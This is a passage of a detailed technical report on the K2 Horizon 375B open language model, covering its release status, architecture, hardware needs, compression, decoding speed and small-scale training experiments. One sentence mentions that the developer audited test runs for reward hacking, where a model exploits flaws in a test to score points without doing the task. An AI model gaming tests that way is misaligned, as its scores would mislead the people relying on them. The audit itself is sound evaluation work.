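# K2 Horizon 375B: design, training and benchmark results

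## What K2 Horizon 375B is and what has been published about it

K2 Horizon 375B is a large language model that the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released on 3 September 2026. It is the flagship of a family of six models released that day. IFM designed the family for reasoning and for agent tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a web browser or office files. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run the flagship. IFM also promised to publish nearly everything used to build the model: the training data, the code, the logs of the training runs, and saved copies of the model from earlier in its training. Developers of models this large rarely publish this much. By November 2026 IFM had published most of this material, though some of the training data was missing.

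### IFM and its earlier models

IFM belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). IFM was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to the release announcement by MBZUAI (2026). Its founder, Eric Xing, is also the university's president. Besides the K2 series, IFM's models include Jais, a language model for Arabic, and PAN, which simulates real-world environments.

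The K2 models are part of LLM360, an open research lab that releases the code and data behind its models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. LLM360 has moved its models and datasets to IFM's account on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share such files, and keeps its old account only so that existing links still work.

The flagship's predecessor came out in December 2025. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that IFM trained on about 12 trillion tokens and offered mainly as a base for others to adapt. IFM called it "360-open", meaning that the release included the complete training data and the full training history as well as the finished model. Two of the released datasets are relevant later in this report, TxT360-Midas for the middle stage of training and TxT360-3efforts for the final one. K2 Horizon was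 supposed to be just as open, but for six models and every stage of their development.

### Some terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. The flagship, K2 Horizon 375B, is a mixture of experts (MoE). Most of its parameters are in parallel sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model stores about 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. Its full name, K2-Horizon-375B-A23B, includes both counts.

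Training had three stages, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report that IFM published in November, gives the amounts for each.

- In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of text. Much of that was synthetic data, which other language models or programs had written.
- Mid-training continued on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective material. It also lengthened the context window, the number of tokens that the model can take into account at once, from about 8,000 to about 512,000.
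- Post-training began with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. IFM did this separately for five domains, merged the five resulting models into one by combining their weights, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark for agent tasks also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and prompts and runs the test. The harness can affect the score. When IFM tested its merged model, unfamiliar harness formats were among the weaknesses it found, and it used the last round of fine-tuning to fix them. A trajectory is the record of a single agent run, with the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Trajectories are both test output and training material.

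### The six models

| Model | Design | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Context window | Intended setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | MoE | 23B | 15.1T | 512K | Servers with several GPUs |
| 36B-A4B | MoE | 4B | 22T | 512K | Workstations, local servers |
| 32B | Dense | 32B | 22T | 512K | Workstations, local servers |
| 7B | Dense | 7B | 22T | 512K | Laptops, phones |
| 3.7B | Dense | 3.7B | 22T | 512K | Phones |
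| 0.9B | Dense | 0.9B | 5T | 128K | Watches, glasses |

The context window sizes come from *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick. Cornelißen took them from the models' configuration files because they were not in IFM's launch post.

The six K2 Horizon models broadly share a core architecture and training method, as MBZUAI says, but the flagship was pre-trained differently from four of the others. Those four (3.7B to 36B-A4B) share one 22-trillion-token corpus and one pre-training recipe. The flagship's run started before IFM had finished all of its data pipelines, and it saw about a third fewer tokens. It also lacks "mixture-of-value attention", the new component that MBZUAI advertised for K2 Horizon as a whole but that only the 36B-A4B contains. IFM's controlled comparisons among the four are therefore at best indirect evidence about the flagship.

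### The models it competes with

IFM published its first comparisons in the flagship's model card, the page of documentation that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face. The card for the compressed version, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, sets the flagship beside seven other models. Four are open-weight, which means that their developers publish the weights but not the data and code behind them:

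- GLM 5.2, from the company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. Its weights went up on 16 June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*. (Some sources give 744 billion. SemiAnalysis traces that number to Z.ai's headline figure for the model family; the files themselves contain 753 billion.)
- MiniMax-M3 has 428 billion parameters and 23 billion active, which makes it the closest match to the flagship in size.
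- Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 550 billion and 55 billion active, the most active parameters of the group.
- Inkling is the largest overall, with 975 billion and 41 billion active.

The other three, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, are closed models. Their developers sell access to them and do not disclose their sizes.

The flagship has the fewest parameters of the five open models and ties with MiniMax-M3 for the fewest active parameters, so matching the score of GLM 5.2 or Inkling would count in its favour. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was out by mid-August, before the card appeared, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on the day K2 Horizon was released. The card's table includes neither, so a first place there means first among the eight models it compares.

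### What became public, and when

On 3 September MBZUAI announced that every model came "fully open, with weights, code, training data, and methodology", and called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in the history of AI. Xing told Reuters the same day that the aim was to provide a reference point for "what a truly open model release can look like". *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the Reuters story as published by The Express Tribune, reports that the release also includes intermediate checkpoints so that researchers can retrace the models' development and reproduce the results.

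IFM's announcement was premature for the flagship. In the model card as it stood on 4 September, IFM wrote that the final checkpoint was out and that intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". In the 7B card, however, it described checkpoints, data and code as already public. Cornelißen tried to access the two datasets linked from the cards, one for pre-training and one for mid-training, and got an authorisation error. Neither was among the 17 datasets that IFM had made public by then. Cornelißen concluded that IFM had announced more than it had delivered, and advised checking what is available before planning any work that depends on reproducibility.

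Other IFM releases were also incomplete in those days. The page for one of the promised datasets, IFM's *SFT-Reasoning*, had a full description but no data files that Hugging Face could detect. The card for the sparse mid-sized model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, contained the same "will be released" sentence as the flagship's. In IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, the developers labelled the 32B model "Stage1" and noted that the final checkpoint was still to come.

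The most recent inventory is the one at the front of the technical report, where IFM links each item to its public location. For the flagship the change since September looks like this:

| Item | Early September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public | Public, 758 GB |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Promised | 68 checkpoint tags |
| Training logs | Promised | 8 logged runs |
| Pre-training data (whole family) | Promised; links did not open | Five datasets, 21.6 TB |
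| Mid-training data | Promised; link did not open | Programs to regenerate it |
| Code (whole family) | Training code promised | 17 repositories |

Each of the 68 tags is a label that lets a user load the model exactly as it was at one point in training. The tags cover every stage, so a researcher can test when an ability first appeared, for example, without training a model. Across all six models, IFM counts 380 checkpoints and 58 logged runs. The repositories include the training framework, the reinforcement-learning software, the test harness and the programs that produced the synthetic data.

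IFM releases the models and four of the five datasets under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows modification and commercial use. The fifth dataset, TxT360-v2, is a collection of web and question-answering text under CC BY 4.0, which requires users to credit the source. Cornelißen found the Apache licence on all six model cards in September and remarked on it because other developers often announce a model as open and then attach their own licence.

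### What is still missing

Besides the text in the 21.6 terabytes, the flagship trained on public datasets from other organisations, which IFM does not redistribute. These are mainly NVIDIA's Nemotron collections and a body of source code named RefineCode. IFM's token counts for them add up to about 9.4 trillion, but this is the amount prepared for mixing, and the amount used in training may be quite different. Anyone rebuilding the corpus would have to get these datasets from their original publishers and then repeat IFM's filtering.

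IFM does not redistribute the multilingual text either. This text makes up roughly 7% of the pre-training mixture and covers 17 languages, with far more French and Arabic than any other language. Some of it comes from well-known public collections. The Arabic part is based on the corpus assembled for the Jais models, which includes books and news and may be harder for outsiders to reconstruct.

The mid-training and post-training data comprises 106 million documents and trajectories, about 1.17 trillion tokens. IFM's own pipelines generated three quarters of the trajectories, and IFM offers the pipelines, with documentation for each, instead of the data. Most developers disclose much less about this stage. But rerunning the pipelines would take a lot of computing and produce similar but not identical text, because they draw random combinations of topics and styles and pass them to other companies'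 language models. K2 Horizon is less open in this respect than its predecessor, for which IFM published the mid-training and fine-tuning sets as files.

The reproduction that Xing described to Reuters is therefore possible only in a loose sense. Outsiders can study the flagship's development closely and could follow its recipe, but they cannot rerun its training on identical data from what IFM has released. As Cornelißen noted, IFM's launch post had promised only training data *or* data recipes.

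### Kinds of evidence about the flagship

Because so much is public, some claims about the flagship require less trust in IFM than others. Anyone can check the architecture by opening the configuration files and counting layers and experts, though the counts reveal little about how well the model works. For the learning rate and the data mix, IFM relied on experiments with small models. It compared candidate data mixes on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, used earlier runs of up to 7 billion to work out how prediction error relates to benchmark scores, and extrapolated to larger models. These experiments explain IFM's choices but don't show whether an alternative would have done worse at full size.

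Apart from the gaps above, the data records show what kinds of text the model was trained on. The training logs record the run, including any sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Because they cover only one run, they can't show what would have happened with different settings.

Test scores need more caution because IFM chose the benchmarks and settings for its own tests. For rival models, it used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis when available and otherwise ran them through its own harness. IFM's tests provide the most detailed evidence on agent work, but they are also the evidence over which it had the most control. Independent tests avoid that problem. Artificial Analysis posted its first result for the flagship on launch day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Audits help show whether a score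 can be taken at face value. IFM searched its models' test runs for reward hacking, where a model earns points by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It also separately tested how the models handle harmful requests.

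## The published specification: architecture and hardware needs

K2 Horizon 375B is a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, and other developers have used most of its components for years. The technical report, *K2-Horizon*, lists the model's dimensions in one table. The parameter count and memory needs calculated from these dimensions agree with IFM's published totals.

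### From one token to the next

The model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and stores an embedding, a vector of 6,144 numbers, for each one. It passes each input token's embedding through 61 layers in order. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add an update to the vector, so its width stays at 6,144 throughout.

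Before each part, the model rescales the vector with RMSNorm (root mean square normalization), which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much between layers. Leaving aside a learned scaling factor, it replaces each number $x_j$ with

$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $d$ is 6,144 and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

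After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. This matrix has the same dimensions as the embedding table but its own weights. The model turns the scores into probabilities, and the serving software picks the next token from them. The new token then goes through the same 61 layers, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

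### Attention

In the attention part, the model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get queries, keys and values. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes in. For one attention head, the formula is

$$\text{Attn} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{128}}\right)V$$

where softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and 128 is the length of each query and key.

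Each layer of the flagship has 48 query heads, which can attend to different things in the text, and 8 key-value heads, so six query heads share each set of keys and values. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory by making the key-value cache a sixth of the size it would be with 48 separate sets. During text generation, the server stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in this cache so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

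The formula above takes no account of word order. The flagship adds it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For the token at position $m$, pair $i$ turns by

$$m \cdot \theta^{-i/32}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, 31$$

When the model compares a rotated query with a rotated key, the effect of the rotation depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The first pairs of dimensions rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the last pairs rotate slowly and distinguish distant ones. IFM slowed the rotation by raising the base $\theta$ from 500,000 to 10 million as it extended the context window to 512K.

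These 32 pairs cover 64 of the 128 numbers in each head. The other 64 have no rotation, so the model can use them to match content regardless of position. The other five K2 Horizon models rotate every number.

### Experts and routing

In the first three layers, the feed-forward part is dense and has the SwiGLU form:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

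Two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, each expand the vector from 6,144 numbers to 16,384. The model multiplies the two results number by number ($\odot$), so the gate controls how much of each number gets through. $W_{\text{down}}$ then brings the result back to 6,144.

The other 58 layers are MoE layers. In place of the one large network, each has 192 routed experts, which are small SwiGLU networks with an inner width of 1,792. A router, which is just a matrix of 6,144 by 192, gives every expert a score for the current token. The model runs the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

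$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in K(x)} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $K(x)$ is the set of eight chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $p_i(x)$ is its weight, derived from the router's scores. Each of these layers also has one shared expert of the same size, which processes every token. IFM followed DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design, in combining many small routed experts with a shared one.

The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer. Training the router and the experts together determines which tokens go to which experts, without anyone assigning the experts subjects.

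In each MoE layer, a token uses nine experts with a combined inner width of 16,128, close to the dense layers' 16,384. An MoE layer therefore does about as much computation per token as a dense layer but stores about 21 times as many feed-forward weights.

### Counting the parameters

Each expert has three 6,144 by 1,792 matrices, for a total of 33.0 million parameters. The attention part of each layer has 88.1 million parameters, in two 6,144 by 6,144 matrices (query and output) and two 6,144 by 1,024 matrices (key and value).

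| Component | Calculation | Stored | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 58 layers × 192 × 33.0M (8 active) | 367.82B | 15.33B |
| Shared experts | 58 layers × 33.0M | 1.92B | 1.92B |
| Attention | 61 layers × 88.1M | 5.37B | 5.37B |
| Dense feed-forward parts | 3 layers × 302.0M | 0.91B | 0.91B |
| Routers | 58 layers × 1.2M | 0.07B | 0.07B |
| **Without embeddings** | | **376.09B** | **23.59B** |
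| Embedding table and output matrix | 2 × 250,624 × 6,144 | 3.08B | 3.08B |
| **With embeddings** | | **379.17B** | **26.67B** |

The parts in the last column add up to 0.01B too much because of rounding. The subtotals match the 376.087 billion stored and 23.590 billion active parameters that IFM gives for the model without its embeddings. The "375B" and "A23B" in the name are rounded labels for these figures.

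vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide to running the flagship with the open-source serving program vLLM, lists larger parameter counts for the same model, at 379.17 billion stored and 26.67 billion active. Both counts include the 3.08 billion parameters in the embedding table and output matrix, which IFM excludes. For the same reason, vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-36B* lists 5.95 billion active parameters, while IFM's own count is 4.67 billion.

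The hardware reads about 25.1 billion parameters to produce each token. This differs slightly from both counts because the model uses the whole output matrix at every step but only one row of the embedding table. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 50 GB, which IFM reports as 46.8 GiB. (IFM uses both units; a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) IFM's dense 32B model reads 62.4 GiB per step, so the 375B model reads less data per token even though it stores more than ten times as many parameters.

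### New components that the flagship lacks

IFM introduced three architectural components with K2 Horizon: mixture-of-value attention (MoVA), a softplus attention gate and grouped RMSNorm. The flagship has none of them.

The softplus gate, like MoVA, is only in the 36B-A4B. MoVA applies the idea of experts to attention. An ordinary layer computes values with one matrix, while the 36B-A4B has 64 value experts and a router that picks four for each token. The model caches only the mixture of the four, so the cache doesn't grow.

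The gate multiplies each number in the attention output by a positive factor, which the model computes with the softplus function:

$$\text{softplus}(x; \beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The softplus factor can exceed 1, whereas the sigmoid gate used in many other models has a factor between 0 and 1 and can only weaken the output. IFM set $\beta$ to $\log 2$, which makes the factor 1 when $x$ is 0, so the gate has almost no effect at the start of training.

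The parameter count confirms that the flagship has neither gate matrices nor value experts. The sum in the table above assumes ordinary attention and already accounts for the full count. A gate matrix in every layer would add about 2.3 billion parameters, and 64 value experts per layer would add about 24 billion.

In its detailed description, *K2-Horizon* limits grouped RMSNorm to four models (the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B), although its opening list of contributions describes the technique as used "across the family". Grouped RMSNorm splits a vector into groups and normalizes each separately, which limits how large any single number can become. With ordinary RMSNorm, the limit is the square root of the vector's length, about 78 for the flagship. The 7B divides its 4,096 numbers into four groups of 1,024, so its limit is 32. The architecture table gives the flagship one group, which makes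 the formula the same as ordinary RMSNorm.

At the end of pre-training, the 36B-A4B came within 1.2 to 3.7 points of the dense 32B on four benchmarks while using about a seventh as many active parameters. But it has MoE layers as well as MoVA, so the comparison doesn't show how much MoVA contributed.

### Memory and GPUs

IFM publishes the flagship's weights in BF16, a number format that uses two bytes per parameter, so the 379.17 billion parameters take up 758 GB (706 GiB). All of them must be in memory because the model may use any of its experts for the next token.

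The key-value cache comes on top of that. For each token of context, it holds a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 8 heads in each of 61 layers:

$$2 \times 128 \times 8 \times 61 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 249{,}856\ \text{bytes}$$

The key-value cache takes about 250 KB (244 KiB) per token. A full context of 524,288 tokens needs 131 GB (122 GiB), and each concurrent conversation needs its own cache. Without grouped-query attention, the cache for one full context would take 786 GB, more than the weights.

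NVIDIA's H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory. Six could hold the weights, but the remaining 88 GB would not be enough for a full context. The usual choice is an eight-GPU server, the kind IFM also used for training. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves 370 GB for the cache and the server's working memory. Eight also suits the architecture, since each GPU can take one of the eight key-value heads in every layer. ApX's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a third-party listing with a memory calculator, also gives eight H200s as the minimum, even for a single user with an 8K context.

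How much context fits in practice depends on the serving software. In December, IFM tested an add-on for faster decoding on one of these servers. Local Model Watch's *「K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル* (2026) reports that the cache filled up at about 51 simultaneous requests, with inputs of about 16,000 tokens and outputs of 4,096. That is roughly a million tokens, or 260 GB, if the server reserves space for the full length of each request. The same server could hold about two conversations at the maximum length.

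The published instructions are for shorter contexts. Those for vLLM set the limit at 131,072 tokens, a quarter of the maximum, which reduces the largest possible cache for one conversation to 33 GB. The *K2-Horizon* page for SGLang, another serving program, describes its developers' tests on eight H200s. The developers launched the server twice, ran speed tests and a full mathematics benchmark, and had no failed requests. But the speed tests used inputs of 8,192 tokens, so they don't show how the server performs with half a million.

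### Compressed versions

IFM also offers the flagship in two quantized formats, FP8 and NVFP4, which store weights in 8 and 4 bits instead of 16. Numbers with so few bits can take only a few different values, so both formats store the weights in small blocks, each with its own scaling factor.

In both versions, IFM compressed only the routed experts, which hold 97% of the parameters, so compressing the rest would have gained little. IFM also tried FP8 on nearly everything, which saved another 6 GiB but lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 0.9 points. Compressing only the routed experts left that average practically unchanged from the original.

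| Version | Weights | Weights read per token | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 758 GB | 50 GB | 91.7 |
| FP8 | 391 GB | 35 GB | 91.8 |
| NVFP4 | 230 GB | 28 GB | 91.2 |

The amounts of data read per token for the compressed versions follow from the parameter count. FP8 cuts storage almost in half but reduces the data read per token by only 30%, because the routed experts make up a smaller share of the active parameters than of the stored ones. Neither compressed version shrinks the key-value cache. IFM says it is working on cache compression and will release it separately.

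By size alone, the FP8 weights would fit on four H200s. But IFM explains in the model card that the experts can't be split with tensor parallelism, a common method that cuts every matrix into equal slices, one for each GPU. The FP8 weights come in blocks of 128 by 128, and an expert's inner width of 1,792 is 14 blocks, which doesn't divide evenly by four or eight. The server has to use expert parallelism, which places whole experts on each GPU. With eight GPUs, each one gets 24 of the 192 experts in a layer.

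NVFP4 is for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, which can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers. This requires the activations (the intermediate results that the weights multiply) to have 4 bits too, and IFM had to fix part of their scaling in advance from a sample of text. In an MoE model, an expert that the router rarely picks would process very little of the sample, so its scale might be too small for its largest inputs. IFM therefore sent every token in the sample through every expert. The scales may now be larger than necessary, which rounds small values more coarsely, but IFM considered that less harmful than cutting off large values.

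On the three benchmarks that IFM used to compare formats, the released NVFP4 version scored 0.74 points below the original. With the same 4-bit weights, the score was 0.07 points below the original using 8-bit activations and 0.75 points above it using 16-bit activations. IFM concluded that the loss comes from rounding the activations. That may be right, but each score comes from a single run, and compressing the weights should not make a model better, so the 0.75-point gain suggests that differences of this size are partly chance.

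The averages in the table come from short-input benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, coding, knowledge and reasoning. IFM notes that benchmarks like these do not establish accuracy at the full context length, and it gives no agent-task scores for the flagship in this comparison. Small errors could matter more over hundreds of steps, so it makes sense to test a compressed version on long agent tasks before using it for them.

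IFM has not released the flagship in GGUF or MLX, the formats people use to run models on personal computers. All five smaller models are available in GGUF.

### Speed

When a model writes for one user, moving data usually takes more time than the arithmetic. For every new token, the GPUs read the active weights and the conversation's whole key-value cache. At the start of a conversation, they read little more than the 50 GB of weights. At about 200,000 tokens, the cache matches those weights in size, and at the full 524,288 tokens, each step moves 3.6 times as much data as at the start. IFM measured a substantial slowdown in all six models.

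Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives an outside measurement of 119 tokens per second, against a comparison figure of 75, and describes the model as notably fast. Speed also depends on the hardware and how many people are using the server, so a private installation may be faster or slower.

How long an answer takes depends on how much the model reasons first. vLLM lists low, medium and high reasoning levels. IFM recommends always using high, which it used for all of its reported results, and allowing at least 32,768 tokens of output. At 119 tokens per second, generating that many tokens would take about four and a half minutes.

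### The Uno adapters

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. But the draft model must be trained and kept in memory. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Uno, a method that needs no draft model. It adds a small set of extra weights, an adapter, to the language model and trains only the adapter to guess a whole block of tokens in one pass. The team, mostly from IFM, reports speedups of up to three times.

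With Uno, each round of decoding takes two passes. In the first, the model with its adapter drafts a block of tokens. In the second, the original model computes its own probabilities for the same positions. If the original model gives a drafted token the probability $p$ and the draft gave it $q$, the server accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the block and draws a replacement token in proportion to how much the draft underestimated each token's probability. The accepted text follows exactly the same probabilities as text from the original model alone, so IFM calls the method lossless. A block of $B$ tokens yields between 2 and $B+1$ tokens per round. In the worst case, the server uses two passes to produce two tokens, the same rate as ordinary decoding.

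When the technical report came out in November, IFM had adapters for only two models, the 7B and the 0.9B. The speedup of up to 2.2 times in the report's summary is for the 7B with a single request. With 64 requests at once, the adapter made the 7B 1.5 times as fast. Training the 7B's adapter took about 60 hours on 64 H200s. IFM's release, *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno*, contains only the adapter, and users download the model separately.

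The flagship got its own adapter on 6 December 2026. It uses Uno-Plus, a new version of the method that adds a small module to adjust each drafted token to the ones before it. On eight H200s, IFM measured a speedup of 1.68 times for a single request and 1.30 to 1.42 times for 8 to 64 simultaneous requests, according to Local Model Watch. On another benchmark, with fixed input lengths from 1K to 16K, the gains were smaller, from 1.04 to 1.43 times. Local Model Watch's *IFM K2-Horizonシリーズ向け推測デコーディング適応器Uno-Plus公開* (2026) gives the corresponding speedups for the 7B as 2.40 times for one request, falling to 1.47 times for 64.

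The flagship speeds up less than the 7B even though its drafts are slightly better. With blocks of eight, the flagship averages 4.87 tokens per round and the 7B averages 4.42. The flagship's rounds must therefore take longer relative to its ordinary steps. Dividing the tokens per round by the speedup for a single request suggests that a round takes roughly as long as three ordinary steps on the flagship and two on the 7B.

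The likely reason is the MoE design. A dense model reads the same weights whether it checks one token or eight, but the flagship's router chooses experts separately for each token in the block. If it chose at random, eight tokens would need about 55 different experts in each layer, compared with eight for a single token, and the GPUs would have to read all their weights. The actual number is probably lower, because neighbouring tokens may well share experts.

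## Small experiments that set the learning rate, batch size and data mix

IFM had the resources to train the flagship only once, so it chose the main settings beforehand by training many small models and extrapolating from the results. *K2-Horizon* describes these experiments in enough detail for readers to judge how well they support each choice.

### Learning rate

During training, an algorithm called an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction error. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low wastes data because the model learns little from each token.

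IFM trained dense models of various sizes, with the same number of tokens per parameter, and tried a range of learning rates on each. The best rate fell roughly with the square root of model size:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters without embeddings, in billions, and $c$ is a constant. A model four times as large gets half the learning rate. IFM gave the flagship a peak rate of $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, which corresponds to

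$$c = 1.4 \times 10^{-4} \times \sqrt{23.59} = 6.8 \times 10^{-4}$$

For the other five K2 Horizon models, $c$ is between $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $8.6 \times 10^{-4}$. Those values would have given the flagship a rate between $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, so IFM's choice was slightly low.

IFM used a similar rule for the predecessor, *K2-V2*. It extrapolated the learning rate in inverse proportion to the model's width, so for a dense model the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. But IFM picked the final rate, $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, by looking at comparable models such as Llama 3 70B, then checked it against the extrapolation. That rate is at least 1.4 times what the new rule would give a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison is loose because the two runs lowered their rates on different schedules, but it suggests that quite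 different rates can work.

IFM doesn't report the sizes of the models in the sweep, or how much worse they did at learning rates near the best one. Without those numbers, it is hard to say how much a learning rate 20% too low would hurt performance.

### Adding experts

The sweep used dense models, and it isn't obvious which parameters to count when applying its rule to a mixture of experts. IFM used the flagship's 23.59 billion active parameters. Counting all 376 billion stored parameters would have given a learning rate a quarter as high.

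To test whether the best learning rate depends on the number of experts, IFM trained small MoE models with six layers and a width of 256. It increased the number of experts from 4 to 128 and kept two active per token. The best learning rates were between $3.16 \times 10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, with no steady trend as the number of experts grew. A dense model and the model with 128 experts both did best at $7.5 \times 10^{-3}$.

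The results are noisy, as IFM acknowledges, and the batch size and length of training also varied with the number of experts, which could have hidden a trend. Still, going from 4 to 128 experts multiplies the stored parameters by more than 25. If the best learning rate depended on stored parameters, it should have dropped about fivefold, and a drop that large would probably have been visible. The experiment therefore reasonably supports counting active parameters, though it can't determine the best rate to within a factor of two. The tests also cover the flagship's sparsity, since it activates one in 24 of its routed experts and the sparsest test model activated one in 64. However, the flagship is 24 times as wide as the test models.

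### Batch size and weight decay

The optimizer averages over a batch of text before each adjustment to the model's weights. Halving the batch doubles the number of adjustments but makes each one noisier, if the amount of training data is fixed. Large batches let more GPUs work in parallel.

IFM first planned a batch of 67 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a model with a similar amount of training data, had used 63 million. To test the plan on small models, IFM scaled the batch down with the square root of the number of training tokens $D$:

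$$B_{\text{small}} = B_{\text{large}} \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{small}}}{D_{\text{large}}}}$$

IFM then compared the scaled-down batch with a batch half that size in three dense models, which had 61 layers like the flagship but were much narrower. For each model and batch size, it tried nine learning rates and kept the best.

| Model width | Scaled-down batch | Training loss after halving | Validation loss after halving |
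|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.4M tokens | −2.7% | −1.1% |
| 640 | 1.7M tokens | −5.1% | +0.1% |
| 768 | 2.1M tokens | −3.4% | −0.4% |

Validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held out from training, is a better guide than training loss to how well a model has learned. It barely changed, but IFM still halved the flagship's batch size to 34 million tokens.

Choosing the smaller batch is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. IFM tested only two batch sizes, so an even smaller one might have been better. A scaling law had suggested about 9.3 million tokens per batch for the predecessor. Adjusting that for the flagship's 15.1 trillion training tokens with the square-root rule gives about 10 million, less than a third of what IFM used. IFM says practical constraints also influenced the final settings, and the number of GPUs may have been one of them.

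Weight decay, another optimizer setting, shrinks the weights slightly at every step so that the effect of old adjustments fades. IFM measures how long they last, as a fraction of the whole run, with

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta \lambda T}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $T$ the number of steps. The flagship's weight decay of 0.073 over 450,000 steps gives $\tau = 0.22$, or about a fifth of the run. For the four models from 3.7B to 36B-A4B, IFM made $\tau$ proportional to one over the square root of tokens per active parameter. The flagship doesn't fit that pattern. Its $\tau$ is about twice as long as the pattern would give.

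### Three candidate data mixes

IFM had to decide how much of each kind of text to include in pre-training. It compared three mixes:

| Share of training tokens (%) | Web-heavy | SFT-heavy | Math-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| SFT and other instruction data | 4.1 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7 | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| Reasoning about code | 11.6 | 9.9 | 14.0 |
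| Source code | 13.4 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Synthetic texts showing planning, reasoning and similar behaviours | 16.4 | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| Multilingual text | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

SFT data is material for supervised fine-tuning, which developers normally save for the end of training.

In 1.5-billion-parameter models, the SFT-heavy mix averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for the web-heavy mix, and led at every checkpoint IFM evaluated. Many developers would have chosen it for the larger model on that evidence. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), one common method, RegMix, assumes that the ranking of mixes stays largely the same as models grow, while other methods allow the best mix to change with scale.

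IFM expected the ranking of the data mixes to change with model size. It reasoned that SFT and math data help a small model quickly but the benefit soon levels off, while the variety in web text becomes more useful as a model's capacity grows. It therefore compared the mixes by the scores it predicted for large models.

### Predicting the scores of large models

The prediction had two stages. In the first, IFM trained 33 small models on each mix, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 59 billion training tokens. It measured their loss on several validation sets drawn from different kinds of text, in bits per byte:

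$$\text{loss} = \frac{\log_2(\text{perplexity})}{\text{bytes per token}}$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently. For each mix and validation set, IFM fitted a scaling law, a formula that gives the loss for any number of parameters and training tokens. It used these formulas to estimate the losses of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters after 20 trillion tokens.

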